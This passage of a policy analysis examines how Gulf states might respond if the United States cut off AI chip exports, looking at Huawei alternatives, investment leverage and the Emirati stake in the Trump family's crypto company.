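American critics of export controls warn most often that buyers will turn to Huawei, but so far Huawei has had little to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. The next month, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered older chips to potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The quantities were in the low thousands, and Huawei had not completed a deal.

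Huawei planned a large increase in production of its Ascend 910C chips, to about 600,000 in 2026, according to another Bloomberg report. Each performs roughly a third as many operations a second as a GB300, so the entire planned output would equal about 190,000 GB300s, well under half of what Stargate UAE alone would need. Chinese companies want those chips too, and would want them more if the AI OVERWATCH Act cut them off from Nvidia's best products and from data centers abroad.

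A Gulf buyer would also take a legal risk, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export rules, even outside China. G42 would be unlikely to take that risk while it still hoped to buy from Nvidia, but an indefinite American cutoff would remove that hope. A long cutoff could also give Chinese manufacturers a rich customer willing to pay for new production. In the first year or two, though, buying from Huawei would mostly serve to embarrass Washington.

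The Gulf governments could respond more quickly by holding back investment. The UAE's matching promise would stop growing without new chips, and both governments could let other projects lapse without announcing anything. But if the slowdown also limited American data centers, those data centers would need less foreign money. Retaliation outside AI might hurt more. For example, Etihad could buy fewer aircraft from Boeing, which would still want the orders despite the slowdown.

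Gulf investors also own parts of American AI companies. MGX has backed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*. xAI named MGX and Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding among the investors in its December 2024 funding round. In November 2026, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI, which had just signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

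A minority shareholder cannot order an AI company to ignore American law, and selling its shares in protest would mean accepting a lower price. Threatening to skip the next funding round would be more effective, at least against a company that needed the money. Such companies might argue against restrictions on the Gulf without anyone asking them to. But AI companies have still discussed limits despite Emirati investment. OpenAI's leaders published their proposal to restrict the most capable models less than four weeks after the Abu Dhabi agreements became public.

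Saudi Arabia and the UAE could also keep running the chips they already had. This would undermine a slowdown most, particularly at the sites Humain runs itself. Tracking software and the Chip Security Act would help Washington locate the chips but might not reveal how they were being used.

If the United States stopped supplying AI chips to the Gulf but not to other countries, the UAE could fund data centers elsewhere. In February 2025 it agreed to help finance an AI campus of about 1 gigawatt in France, which can buy most American AI chips more freely than the UAE can. The Gulf would then host less computing power, but the world would have about as much as before, so cutting off only the Gulf would do little for safety.

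None of these responses would be severe enough to deter a president who thought advanced AI was dangerous. They would matter more to a president who was undecided, or who wanted a small safety gain from halting exports without restricting American companies.

### The Emirati stake in the Trump family's crypto company

In early 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser who chairs G42 and MGX, had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial for $500 million. The two sides signed the deal in January 2025, days before Trump took office and four months before the UAE framework, and did not disclose it.

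Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, brought up the stake again when BIS eased the UAE's chip controls in July 2026. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, she cited the president's financial disclosure. She said he had made $1.4 billion from his crypto ventures in 2025, including $263 million in connection with the deal. She called the arrangement corrupt and said the eased controls benefited G42 and MGX despite the risk that technology would reach China. She and other Senate Democrats asked for hearings on whether the Emirati investments had influenced decisions on chips and arms sales.

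World Liberty has denied any connection between the investment and chip policy. CNBC found no evidence in the July rule that the UAE's dealings with the company had influenced the Commerce Department, but a regulation would not record such a motive. The rule also has ordinary explanations. American companies wanted the sales, the UAE had helped in the war with Iran, and eight American companies received the same exemption from chip licences as G42. These explanations don't rule out a serious conflict of interest.

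A later president could probably disown a tainted deal more easily at home by describing it as Trump's private bargain rather than a national promise. Other governments might conclude that the problem was specific to Trump and worry less about their own agreements. Abu Dhabi would resent the decision more than an ordinary cancellation, because it would be accused of buying influence as well as losing its chips.

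The corruption concerns would be of limited use in a slowdown. They apply to G42 and MGX, but not to Microsoft's approval or Humain's licences, which a serious limit on computing power would also have to cover. A president who cited both corruption and AI safety would make it easier for Emirati officials to call the safety argument a pretext. The next president takes office in January 2029, a year after Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach 1 gigawatt, so disowning the deal then might affect only the rest of the campus.

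A successor could move the UAE from group A:5 back to a stricter group without accusing anyone of corruption. According to Freifeld, the UAE is the only country in A:5 that does not belong to the multilateral export-control regimes, the groups in which governments coordinate their rules on sensitive goods, and a president could cite that as a less insulting reason for the move.
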